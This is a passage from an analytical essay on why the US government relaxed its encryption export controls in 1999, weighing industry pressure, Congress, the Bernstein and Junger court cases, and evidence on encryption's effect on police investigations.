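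At first the companies seemed willing. Eleven of them, including Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and RSA, formed the Key Recovery Alliance that same month, and its membership eventually passed 65. A spokeswoman for Gore said the administration had "a critical mass of companies" ready to work with it. The alliance wanted different companies' recovery systems to work with each other and with products that had no recovery feature, and it did not back any one method.

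IBM developed a system in which nobody held a copy of the key. Its software wrapped the key in data mathematically related to the key but containing no part of it. IBM compared this to locking a house key in a box and giving each of several neighbors one number from the combination. The neighbors could open the box only by meeting and working out the order of the numbers.

Key recovery products were slow to arrive. *Where the United States Goes the World Will Follow—Won't It?* reports that by September 1997, 37 companies had submitted plans for key recovery and the Commerce Department had approved 32 of them. Only eight had requested the license exemption for products that included key recovery, and three had received it. Companies had a reason to submit plans whatever they thought of key recovery, because a plan allowed them to export 56-bit products in the meantime.

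Jarvis and Martin could not determine how many companies were sincere. Bidzos told them that some wanted to help and others just did not want to refuse a government proposal. His company belonged to the alliance, but in September 1997 he wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to "all of our personal and professional lives". Some alliance members later joined Americans for Computer Privacy and lobbied against making key recovery mandatory.

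Businesses also wanted less key recovery than the police did. The police wanted access to both stored files and messages in transit. Businesses wanted a spare key for stored files, in case an employee lost the original, but had much less use for one that unlocked messages in transit, because the sender can resend a message that fails to arrive. In May 1997 the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had industry funding, published a study in which leading cryptographers warned that key recovery on the scale the police wanted would make systems less secure and far more expensive.

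Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a product that would let American authorities read their messages. The administration hoped to solve this by persuading other governments to adopt key recovery too. But the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines in 1997 that merely allowed key recovery, and the European Commission opposed it that October.

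In April 1998, Commerce Secretary William Daley said that the policy was right but its implementation had failed. Five months later, the White House dropped the key recovery requirement for 56-bit exports, which removed companies' main incentive to build key recovery. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled a general understanding that "it wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work". Industry could defeat key recovery by doing very little, but it could not defeat the remaining export limits that way, because the government could enforce them just by refusing licenses.

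### SAFE, PROTECT and the summer of 1999

The companies needed Congress to remove the limits against the administration's wishes. Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, had introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, or SAFE, to loosen them. In 1997 two of the five House committees that considered his bill rewrote it to keep or tighten the controls, and the full House never voted on it. In the Senate, the only export reform bill to make progress was Senator John McCain's, which the administration supported. It encouraged key recovery and set conditions for exporting 56-bit products that lacked it.

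A House aide interviewed in January 1998 for the Houston article said supporters of the controls had the easier task, since a stalemate in Congress left the existing rules in place.

Goodlatte introduced his bill again on 25 February 1999, and this time 257 of the 435 members of the House sponsored it, including most leaders of both parties. The same five committees considered it, one of them under a new name, and by 23 July they had produced five different versions, which the Congressional Research Service compares.

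| House committee | Effect on exports | Notable addition |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | Looser controls | Criminal penalties for using encryption to further a crime |
| Commerce | Looser controls | A crime of refusing to decrypt information when a court orders it |
| International Relations | Looser controls | Consultation with the FBI and drug enforcement officials on exports to major drug-producing countries |
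| Armed Services | More presidential power to restrict exports | No criminal penalties for using encryption to further a crime |
| Intelligence | More presidential power to restrict exports | More detailed criminal penalties, and money for an FBI technical center |

The House Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor, would have had to choose among these versions or combine them, but it took no action.

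McCain had meanwhile changed direction. In April 1999 he and three other senators introduced the PROTECT Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved on 23 June. It would have immediately freed products with keys of up to 64 bits from export controls. From the start of 2002, companies could also have exported products using the government's new 128-bit encryption standard. According to a sponsor at a U.S. Senate hearing that June, they could have exported strong products immediately wherever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. Given how many foreign products had been counted, that clause might have freed many products for export.

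The Defense and Justice Departments opposed both bills, so a presidential veto was a real possibility. Overriding one would have required two-thirds majorities in both chambers. In the House, that meant 290 votes if every member voted, 33 more than SAFE had sponsors. Some sponsors might also have withdrawn their support from a version that the Armed Services or Intelligence Committee had rewritten. SAFE was therefore far from becoming law over Clinton's objection. But a veto would have set Clinton, and Gore, who was running to succeed him, against the computer industry and a majority of the House.

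The White House announced its new policy on 16 September 1999, eight weeks after the last House committees finished with SAFE. Edward Black, president of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said in a statement from CCIA (2000) that SAFE "really provided the impetus for this new policy". He had lobbied for the bill and was thanking its sponsors, so he had reason to flatter them. In a 2003 article that Jarvis and Martin discuss, Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields similarly claimed that the White House abandoned key escrow knowing that Congress would otherwise pass SAFE.

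By acting first, the administration kept more control than it would have had if SAFE had passed. It could still review products before export, and a later president could tighten the rules without going to Congress. For that reason, privacy groups kept asking for a law. But the September policy gave away more than the immediate 64-bit limit in McCain's PROTECT bill. If officials had only wanted to relieve the pressure from Congress, they could have supported that bill and bargained over its clause on foreign products. They must have thought that PROTECT would not stop SAFE, or had reasons for going further that had little to do with either bill.

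Industry also gave advice inside the government. In July 1999 the export council's encryption subcommittee sent the Commerce Department new recommendations for the officials working out the policy. The subcommittee, PECSENC (1999), forwarded them to Daley on 25 August, three weeks before the announcement. Its chairman, William Crowell, ran Cylink, which sold encryption equipment. The advice arrived early enough for officials to use, but that does not show that they followed it.

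The final rules are better evidence of industry's influence. The Congressional Research Service found that computer companies were satisfied with them, while the American Civil Liberties Union and other privacy groups thought they were still too burdensome for individuals. The government had also relaxed the controls for banks, insurers and online merchants before it relaxed them for ordinary users. We would expect this pattern if the government was mainly trying to satisfy business. The near-complete freedom to export published source code fits less well, because it also helped hobbyists and academics who had nothing to sell.

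### What eleven participants remembered

Jarvis and Martin tried to settle the question of influence by interviewing people who had taken part. Between October 2020 and March 2021 they approached 55 people, including former cabinet secretaries, intelligence officials, executives and campaigners, and 11 agreed to be interviewed. Jarvis spoke to them by video between January and March 2021, asking everyone the same questions, generally in the same order.

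Besides Baker, Bidzos and Reinsch, the group included Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption; Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI and supported the Clipper chip; and Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA. It also included lobbyists, privacy advocates and a cryptographer.

Jarvis and Martin compared four possible reasons for the end of key escrow: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, the court challenges, the conflict with Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign markets. They concluded that industry's objections were most likely decisive and that the other three mattered much less. McConnell is their most valuable witness because he was close to the decisions and had no sales to protect. He called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" and said that officials found its arguments easier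 to hear than those about privacy. Even Denning, who had been on the other side, thought industry had perhaps played the largest role. Reinsch was more cautious and did not think there was a single cause, but he considered "fierce industry resistance" an important one.

George disagreed. "I didn't see industry as being a big influencer," he said, and he gave more weight to the courts and to public anger over privacy. Jarvis and Martin question whether he was well placed to judge, since he worked in the part of the NSA that protects American information, away from the lobbying. Their doubt is fair, but it also applies to others in the group, because Baker had left the NSA in 1994 and several campaigners could only see the government's decisions from outside.

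Baker accepted that industry had been effective but thought its central claim had never been tested. The companies said foreigners would not buy products with key escrow, and "nobody looked too closely". He suggested that an American company selling in Turkey could have left the keys there, under the control of Turkish courts. Customers might have accepted that, but no company wanted to try it. Officials could hardly overrule the industry about its own customers, since, as Baker said, nobody relies on the NSA for market studies. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology likewise said the argument became almost immovable "whether that argument was true or not". If they are right, industry could have decided the policy even if its forecasts were badly wrong.

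Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that former officials may be unable to discuss classified matters and that people on all sides may want to defend their reputations. The sample is also small, at eleven people, and four out of five of those approached did not take part. Bidzos and the software association's lobbyist had helped to run industry's campaign, so they had good reason to think it mattered.

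The choice of questions may have affected the result. Jarvis asked everyone about the influence of industry, private cryptographers and the court cases, but the list of questions has none about Congress. Jarvis and Martin then treat how little people said about Congress as evidence that it was less important. They also did not include among their four causes the possibility that officials had come to think encryption was less harmful than they had feared.

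The most serious limit of Jarvis and Martin's study for this question is the period it covers. They explain why the government gave up on key escrow, which they place around late 1997, although the formal requirement lasted until September 1998. The administration kept strict limits on most exports of strong encryption for another year after that. SAFE did not have its 257 sponsors until 1999, and the Bernstein case had not yet reached its most important ruling, so the explanations that compete with industry pressure were at their weakest in the years they studied. Their findings are not direct evidence that industry also decided the outcome in 1999, but they make it more plausible, since many of the same people were lobbying the same administration.

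McConnell and Reinsch also explained why security officials might listen to the companies. If foreigners were going to buy strong encryption anyway, Reinsch said, it was better for them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that Washington knew nothing about. This made the industry's commercial interest look like a security interest. But this argument holds only if foreign products are good enough to attract customers. If American companies had been the only source of strong encryption, foreign buyers would have had to accept weaker products, and the companies would have lost far fewer sales.

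## The case that the courts forced the change

Some opponents of the controls were academics and programmers who wanted to publish encryption code, not sell it, and three of them sued the government for the right to do so. They argued that source code expresses ideas to people who can read it, so requiring a license to post it was a prior restraint on speech. One of the three, Daniel Bernstein, won in a federal appeals court on 6 May 1999, and the White House announced its new policy four months later.

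### Source code as speech

Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce data to a short string from which nobody can work out the original. He thought this was absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it. According to the appeals ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson 1999), the State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a license to publish the source code, instructions in English and even his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said its rules did not restrict the paper after all.

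His lawyers had to show that people use source code to communicate. Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, gave the court the example of square roots. The square root of X is the number that gives X when multiplied by itself, but this definition does not explain how to find it. An ancient method finds it by guessing, dividing X by the guess, averaging the result with the guess, and repeating with the average as the new guess. Starting from a guess of 1, two rounds give the square root of 2 to within 0.2 percent. A few lines of code can express this method exactly, and other programmers can read them. Cryptographers use code in the same way, because the security of a system often depends on details that are hard to state precisely in English.

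Snuffle was a good test case because it was clearly an explanation. The code was less than four printed pages long and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

If publishing code is speech, a licensing rule needs strict safeguards. The Supreme Court requires officials to decide within a short, fixed time and to allow a prompt appeal to a judge. The export rules met neither requirement. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. Officials could also refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave them no narrower standard.

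### The government's answer

The government's lawyers did not seriously dispute that cryptographers use code to exchange ideas, but they argued that the rules targeted what code does. A programmer can convert source code with a few keystrokes into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The computer will then encrypt messages for someone who has never read the code. On this view, exporting a disk of encryption code is more like exporting a machine than publishing an article.

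This argument won the first case decided. In 1994, the State Department cleared Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* for export. Phil Karn, a programmer, then asked whether a disk containing the code printed in the book could be exported too, and the department classed the disk as a munition.

Karn sued, and Judge Richey ruled for the government on 22 March 1996 in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey 1996). Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but found that the government was restricting it for reasons unrelated to the ideas in it. Such a restriction is lawful if it serves an important public interest and limits speech no more than necessary. Karn objected that the control served no interest because the code was already available abroad. Richey refused to examine this objection because he considered it a foreign policy judgment for the president.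 He added that without the controls, foreign targets would have more encryption products to choose from.

Officials defended treating print and disk differently because someone with only the book had to type or scan the code before using it, and Karn conceded that this took more time and effort. But the argument grew weaker as scanners improved, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. The exemption for print also let government lawyers argue in court that the government was leaving scientific discussion alone.

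In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Commerce Department's note on printed code "intriguing if somewhat baffling". She concluded that the exception for printed code "makes little or no sense and is untenable," according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on the case.

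### Bernstein's victories

Patel ruled on 15 April 1996, less than a month after the Karn decision, that source code was speech and that Bernstein's case could go ahead. On 9 December she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, but she rejected Bernstein's claim that the rules as a whole were too broad.

By then Clinton had ordered that control of commercial encryption move to the Commerce Department. His order stated that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity, rather than because of any informational value". This was close to the reasoning that had won the government the Karn case, so whoever drafted the order probably had the lawsuits in mind. Patel still struck down the Commerce rules too, on 25 August 1997, and barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone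 else who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle.

The government appealed and lost by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that code loses its protection because it also makes a computer do something. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech. A prior restraint can be lawful if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, but the government did not argue that encryption code met this test. The ruling therefore leaves open how the judges would have treated code that was plainly dangerous to publish.

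Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people want the code for what it does and few can read it. He wrote that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work but should not be able to overturn the rules for everyone. Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

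Fletcher and colleagues stressed that their decision was narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code. People cannot read object code or model weights, so the decision leaves open how courts would treat weights.

### Junger and the fate of the rulings

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He worried that the export rules might force him to keep foreign students out of his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. He also wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him its rules covered four of his five programs. It said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a license for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software.

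Jarvis and Martin report that a judge granted Junger an injunction in late 1996, and count it among the reasons the government's position looked weak. But the case history in the appeals court's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000) includes no such injunction. It records that Junger lost in the district court, where Judge James Gwin ruled in July 1998 that encryption source code was not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it.

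The appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, reversed Gwin's decision on 4 April 2000. Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection. To justify a restriction, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it in "a direct and material way". A judge applying this test would have had to consider the questions that Richey had refused to examine, including whether the controls kept code from foreigners at all. No court examined those questions before the rules changed, and the Sixth Circuit sent the case back for a decision on the new rules.

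The table shows how little legal force the government's defeats had.

| Ruling | Result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Karn, district court, March 1996 | Government won | Karn appealed, but the move to Commerce made him apply again, and Commerce refused in November 1997 |
| Bernstein, district court, December 1996 | State Department rules unconstitutional | Commerce rules replaced them three weeks later |
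| Bernstein, district court, August 1997 | Commerce rules unconstitutional | Patel suspended her order after 15 days, pending the appeal |
| Junger, district court, July 1998 | Government won | The Sixth Circuit reversed it in April 2000 |
| Bernstein, Ninth Circuit, May 1999 | Upheld Patel | Never took effect, and the court withdrew it in September 1999 |
| Junger, Sixth Circuit, April 2000 | Source code is protected speech | Binding on federal trial courts in four states, but struck down no rule |

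No court order was forcing the White House to change its policy when it announced the new one on 16 September. The day after Bernstein's victory in the appeals court, the Department of Justice (1999) had announced that the export rules remained "in full effect". The government asked for a rehearing on 21 June, which kept the ruling on hold. On 30 September Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion. Michael Froomkin, a law professor who had welcomed the opinion as a major victory, added a warning to his commentary that it was "NOT law at this time" (Froomkin (1999), in *Statement on the Bernstein decision*).

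The rehearing never took place. After the new rules came out in January 2000, Bernstein himself asked the appeals court to return the case to Patel, according to a list of filings kept by the EFF, the digital rights group that sponsored his suit. The court did so in April. He then challenged what remained of the rules, and at a hearing in October 2002 a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them. In 2003 Patel dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quotes her as saying he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

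### A defeat the government could avoid

A ruling can change policy even if it never takes effect, because officials who expect to lose may prefer to change the policy on their own terms. The government had reasons to do so in the summer of 1999.

The Ninth Circuit covers nine western states, including California, home to Silicon Valley, and Washington, home to Microsoft. The government had asked the judges to limit their ruling to the rules on source code, but Fletcher and colleagues found the encryption rules too intertwined to separate without rewriting them. They therefore upheld Patel's whole declaration, which also covered encryption devices and technology. Even a ruling limited to source code could have undermined the other controls, because foreign companies could have downloaded the code and turned it into products. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*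 (1999), a lawyers' commentary from that May, predicted "an upheaval" in encryption policy if the decision survived.

The commentary also predicted that the case would reach the Supreme Court. A defeat there would have bound the whole country and might have limited export controls on other kinds of technical information. The government avoided that risk by changing the rules first. Its lawyers were still benefiting in August 2002, when they objected in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (McCallum, Shapiro and colleagues, 2002) that Bernstein was citing "an appellate decision that no longer exists". They also acknowledged that the January 2000 rule had removed the requirements "at the heart of" his earlier claims.

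But the government had a reasonable chance of winning. Of the six judges who had ruled on the constitutional arguments by September 1999, three sided with the government (Richey, Gwin and Nelson) and three against it (Patel, Fletcher and Bright). The lawyers who foresaw an upheaval also expected the Supreme Court to find a narrow way to save most of the rules and advised companies to keep applying for licenses.

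The government's earlier behavior also counts against this explanation. After the government lost in December 1996, the Commerce Department issued rules that kept "largely the same export licensing policy", in the words of McCallum and colleagues. When the government lost again in August 1997, it appealed. It relaxed the controls considerably in September 1998, two months after winning in Ohio. Until 1999, the government's concessions did not follow its losses in court. The May 1999 ruling was more serious because it came from an appeals court, but officials had shown that they could lose a case and keep the controls.

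The government also had less drastic ways to satisfy the judges. Fletcher and colleagues objected to open-ended discretion and the lack of deadlines and court review. The government could have fixed those faults and kept licensing source code, or exempted source code and issued new rules for everything else. The judges assumed that Commerce would have controlled devices, object code and technology even if it could not license source code. Their opinion did not require the government to let companies sell browsers with 128-bit encryption.

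### What officials remembered about the cases

The former officials whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed about the end of key escrow disagreed sharply about how much the courts mattered. Bruce McConnell said of the briefs and policy papers that went to senior officials and the president that "there was never mention of these cases as material" to the discussions. The Justice Department had reviewed all of those papers, so its lawyers could have raised the cases. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the lawyers may not have thought the rulings a serious threat, or that the department, which includes the FBI, may have kept quiet to protect a policy the FBI wanted. They have no direct evidence for either.

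Richard George of the NSA called the rulings the "main driver" and said they brought key escrow "to its knees". But he also thought the key issue was public anger about privacy, and that the lawsuits were one part of that anger. Marc Rotenberg, who ran a privacy group, agreed that the cases were influential. Dorothy Denning, who had supported key escrow, did not think they were a big factor, and Schneier, who had opposed it, saw no direct effect.

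McConnell's testimony is the most useful because he described particular documents that he had helped to prepare, while George gave a general impression. But McConnell co-chaired the administration's encryption committee only until 1997, and by then only one trial judge had ruled against the government. His testimony is good reason to doubt that the courts ended key escrow, which the lawsuits did not directly challenge anyway, but it is little evidence of what officials thought after the Ninth Circuit's ruling in May 1999. George stayed at the NSA until 2011, but he too was answering questions about key escrow. None of this testimony settles whether the Ninth Circuit's ruling influenced the new policy that September.

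### Permission, notice and object code

The rules themselves are better evidence of the courts' influence. The January 2000 rule required only notice from people who posted source code publicly. This removed the requirement the judges had objected to most, official approval before publication. The rule kept the technical review for commercial products, and no court had ruled that selling a finished product was speech.

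The timing also fits the view that the courts forced the change. The Congressional Research Service notes that Commerce broadened the exception for source code between the September announcement and the final rule. During those months the government was facing a rehearing in the Bernstein case, with arguments set for 16 December. But Commerce may instead have been responding to the companies and privacy groups that objected to the draft.

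The difficulty of containing code could also explain why the government gave up on controlling published source code. But object code is just as easy to copy, and the January exception did not treat it the same way. According to McCallum and colleagues, the government extended the exception to object code made from public source code only in October 2000. For nine months, the rules therefore distinguished between the source code that Bernstein had won protection for and the object code that the Ninth Circuit had left aside. Officials concerned only with what they could contain would have had little reason to make that distinction. This evidence is modest, since the gap may have been a drafting oversight.

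The lawsuits are a much weaker explanation for why the government let companies sell strong encryption abroad. Most companies kept their source code secret, so they were not publishing ideas for others to read. The government could have allowed the publication of Snuffle and kept the limits on Microsoft's browser. Governments elsewhere also loosened their controls on products without similar court rulings.

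## The case that the harm was too modest to justify the cost

The fourth explanation is that officials had come to weigh the danger of strong encryption differently. Leaks, lost sales and lawsuits could have weakened the controls even if officials still thought it was as dangerous as ever. As strong encryption spread, spies and police would lose some access to information, but companies, citizens and the government itself would gain protection from thieves and foreign spies, and by 1999 the gain looked larger. "Modest" here means small compared with that gain. Encryption does harm by hiding evidence of something else, so the harm depends on how often investigators need a particular message and can't learn its contents another way.

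### Lost evidence and lost intelligence

Police feared that encryption would make wiretaps unintelligible and files on seized computers unreadable. Judges approved only about 1,000 wiretap orders a year in the mid-1990s, but the FBI credited wiretaps with some of its most important cases. The National Research Council published an FBI list of such cases, which included a Chicago gang's plot, on behalf of the Libyan government, to shoot down an airliner with a stolen weapon, and a defense fraud investigation that led to 65 convictions. FBI director Louis Freeh warned Congress in March 1995 that drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would use telephones "with impunity" unless someone dealt with encryption soon.

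The FBI also stressed speed. Detectives building a case can wait weeks for someone to decrypt a file, but preventing a murder may require understanding a call within hours. In the Council's example of a delay, the obstacle was slang rather than encryption. FBI agents tapping police officers suspected of guarding a drug shipment overheard what the bureau believes was a plot to kill someone who had filed a police brutality complaint, but they could not understand the slang in time to prevent the murder.

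The NSA, by contrast, stood to lose access to foreign communications, which it intercepts widely, often from countries friendly to the United States. Diffie and Landau think officials mostly argued about crime because spying on friends is embarrassing and governments never mention it. Officials who wanted to protect their powers of interception still had to give the public a reason, so they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles, who had no popular support and were unlikely to object publicly.

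This choice may have weakened support for the controls inside the government. To suit the police, officials moved their proposals toward court orders against particular people, perhaps with help from foreign judges. Such orders were little use to an agency that wanted to listen broadly and secretly. Diffie and Landau say the intelligence agencies therefore became less vocal in support of the controls. Both worked at Sun Microsystems, which sold computers abroad, and they were judging the agencies' motives from outside.

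Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, gave Jarvis and Martin a rare description of what the agency feared. It expected criminals and hobbyists to write their own encryption. This did not worry it much, because small developers would make mistakes that it could exploit. Baker said the agency would have been happy with a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever try to write an encryption program. The loss it feared would come from large companies' products. Outsiders could not estimate that loss, because they did not know whose messages the NSA was reading or how many of those people would buy American software.

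### How often encryption stopped the police

The claims about crime were easier to check. The National Research Council found in 1996 that encrypted phone calls had not yet caused police significant problems. Criminals tend to use whatever the public uses, and the public hardly used encryption. Encrypting a call also requires a partner with matching equipment, whereas anyone can encrypt a file alone. The Council therefore considered encrypted files a much larger threat to the police than encrypted calls, especially since police seize records in far more cases than they tap telephones.

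The FBI's figures on encrypted files showed a small but fast-growing problem. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning 1997) reports that the bureau's headquarters computer forensics team encountered encryption in 2 percent of 350 cases in 1994 (about 7 cases) and in 5 to 6 percent of 500 cases in 1996 (25 to 30 cases).

Dorothy Denning, who had supported the Clipper chip, then tried to find out what happened in such cases. Starting in late February 1997, she and William Baugh, a vice president of a defense contractor, sent a questionnaire to mailing lists for investigators and intelligence specialists. They also asked the FBI and people attending one of its conferences. They collected more than 20 incidents, according to *Encryption expert revises views* (Garfinkel, 1997), a newspaper article published the day their study came out. The table gives some of the cases from that article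 and from *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Denning and Baugh, 1997), their testimony summarizing the findings that September.

| Case | What investigators did about the encryption | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese death cult | Found the key on a floppy disk | They read the cult's records in 1995 |
| Ramzi Yousef, a terrorist | Got past it | Prosecutors could have convicted him on unencrypted evidence |
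| Edward Leary, the New York subway bomber | A federal agency broke it after city police and outside experts had failed | The files did little to help the case |
| A drug suspect in Maryland | Never broke it | A conviction for drugs, but not for suspected counterfeiting |
| An 11-year-old boy who killed himself after sexual abuse | Could not read his electronic organizer | The investigation had stalled for more than 18 months |

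Encryption had derailed a few investigations, but most went ahead because suspects gave up their keys, police guessed passwords or found flaws in the software, or other evidence was enough. Yousef's case is significant because Freeh had publicly cited the airliner plot in the Philippines, which involved encrypted files, as one of two cases where encryption had already caused trouble. Freeh also told Congress that encryption had frustrated 5 wiretaps in 1995 and 12 in 1996. If he was counting ordinary criminal wiretaps, the 1996 figure is a little over 1% of that year's total.

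The study was far from a proper survey. Investigators who had encountered encryption had more reason to respond, which would exaggerate the problem, but some may have kept quiet about their failures to avoid telling criminals which products worked. Denning had earlier supported controls, which makes the results more credible because they weakened her own case. Garfinkel reports that people had expected her to call for tighter restrictions, and that she instead stopped advocating them and said she no longer had a position. More than 20 years later, she told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto".

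However, Denning and Baugh also told the senators that police had met encryption in an estimated 250 to 500 computer cases in the United States, and that the number was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year. Four years of such growth would produce about 1,300 to 8,000 cases a year. They attributed the police's success so far to weaknesses in the products. A company that recovered data for police and businesses could get into 80 to 85 percent of popular commercial programs, usually because of a flaw outside the encryption itself. Denning and Baugh expected that rate to fall as companies built better products. They thought many criminals would use whatever encryption came with their computers, so what companies put in their main product lines mattered a great deal.

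The study shows that encryption did little harm to criminal investigations while the controls were in force, but this is poor evidence that the controls were unnecessary. Police were coping partly because the encryption in ordinary software was weak. The export rules were one reason it was weak, so the harm might have been greater without them.

The first official count of wiretaps that encountered encryption came after the export rules had changed. Congress required wiretap reports to cover encryption from 2000 onward, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 1,190 completed wiretaps that year. Investigators encountered encryption in 22 of them, but it never stopped them from reading or understanding what they had intercepted. The office's *Wiretap Report 2001* gives 16 such cases for the following year, and encryption did not stop investigators in any of those either.

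These numbers are hard to reconcile with Freeh's 12 frustrated wiretaps in 1996, and the two sets may not have counted the same things. The official reports also leave out seized computers and foreign intelligence. Sixty percent of the wiretaps in 2000 were for portable devices such as cell phones and pagers, so the count provides little evidence about e-mail. Still, if lifting the controls had quickly left police unable to understand most of what they intercepted, these reports should have shown some sign of it.

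### A panel that could see the secrets

Congress had asked for an independent study of encryption well before Denning sent out her questionnaire. A defense law signed on 30 November 1993 required the Secretary of Defense to request one from the National Research Council, covering national security, policing, business and privacy. The Defense and Commerce Departments paid for it. The 16-member committee included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA, and Martin Hellman, who had helped invent public-key encryption. Its chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior State Department official under Reagan. Diffie and Landau recall that many opponents of the administration's encryption policy expected a panel with so many former officials to support the policy.

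The committee instead concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Much of its case was that weak encryption was already doing damage. The National Research Council calculated that a computer could scan about 10 billion words for a dollar, so a thief could cheaply search stolen traffic for credit card numbers. Foreign intelligence services were using state-owned telephone companies to intercept faxes, which then made up about half of all overseas telecommunications. The government's own counterintelligence center believed that such technical operations, including attacks on weak private encryption, accounted for the largest share of American companies' losses of business secrets. Banks, the power grid and air traffic control were also at risk.

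The committee therefore objected to framing the debate as privacy against security. Encryption also serves law enforcement and national security when it prevents someone from stealing trade secrets or breaking into a power company's network. Since the export rules reduced the supply of strong products inside the United States too, a full assessment has to count against them the crimes and espionage that better encryption would have prevented. Nobody could reliably quantify either those crimes and espionage or the intelligence that the controls were protecting.

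Thirteen of the members had security clearances. They concluded that classified material was important in specific cases but not essential to the big picture, and that the public could debate the policy sensibly without it. This is the best available answer to officials who said, in effect, that critics would change their minds if they knew what the government knew. But anyone without a clearance had to take the conclusion on trust, because the members could not publish the classified material it was based on.

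The National Research Council committee thought encryption did more good than harm, but it advised the government to relax the controls progressively rather than eliminate them. Companies could easily export 56-bit products, but could sell stronger ones only to approved companies that agreed to provide decrypted information when the authorities made a lawful request. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust. In 1996, then, even this committee would not have allowed the exports of strong products that the White House allowed three years later.

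The committee also believed that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run, because controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. Someone who accepted its account of the costs and benefits might still have wanted to keep the controls if they expected them to hold for decades. Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy, but the privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg told Jarvis and Martin that the study was very influential in Washington because people saw it as authoritative and independent.

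### What officials said in September 1999

When the White House announced its new policy on 16 September 1999, Attorney General Janet Reno said it would mean "that more terrorists and criminals will use encryption", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999). Her answer was the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act, a bill that would fund an FBI technical center to help police across the country get access to encrypted evidence. It would also let the government keep its methods secret in court, so that using a technique in one trial would not make it useless in later ones. She admitted that the bill gave police no new authority to obtain evidence, but said she was hopeful that their existing powers would be enough.

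When a news report claimed that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the technology industry, John Hamre, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, called this "completely wrong" and said his department had written the first draft of the strategy. He argued that the Defense Department itself needed strong encryption because it was the country's largest single user of computer networks and as vulnerable as anyone else.

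The report that four cabinet members gave Clinton the same day explains why the Defense Department depended on commercial software even though it had its own code-makers. According to *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), the department had mostly run its own communications systems over government circuits 20 years earlier. By 1999, 95 percent of its communications went over public circuits or used commercial software and hardware. It had set aside more than $500 million for a security system that would use a range of encryption products and verify the identities of people on its networks.

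Companies were free to sell the Pentagon any encryption they liked, but many built only one version of a product, and the export rules kept that version weak. Diffie and Landau explain that the military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products. If companies had no reason to put strong encryption in them, the military would have to keep paying for custom equipment, which it could not afford. Looser export rules were a way to get products with stronger encryption at home.

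Hamre also wanted something in return for the intelligence the NSA would lose. He said the new approach would need "significant investment" in new tools and that the department would request the money in its next budget, parts of which he could not discuss. Companies' reports of their foreign sales would also help, because the agencies could learn from them what kinds of encryption they would face.

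Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggest that the NSA did find other ways to read encrypted communications. Jarvis and Martin cite a 2010 British intelligence document that describes an aggressive NSA effort over the previous decade to break widely used internet encryption. The agency used supercomputers, influence over technical standards and help from technology companies. Jarvis and Martin think it may have invested more in covert access after losing the public argument of the 1990s. The document does not connect the effort to the 1999 decision, so their explanation is a guess based on dates. If they are right, giving up the controls harmed the NSA less than its earlier warnings implied, because it replaced some of the access it lost.

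### Reasons or justifications

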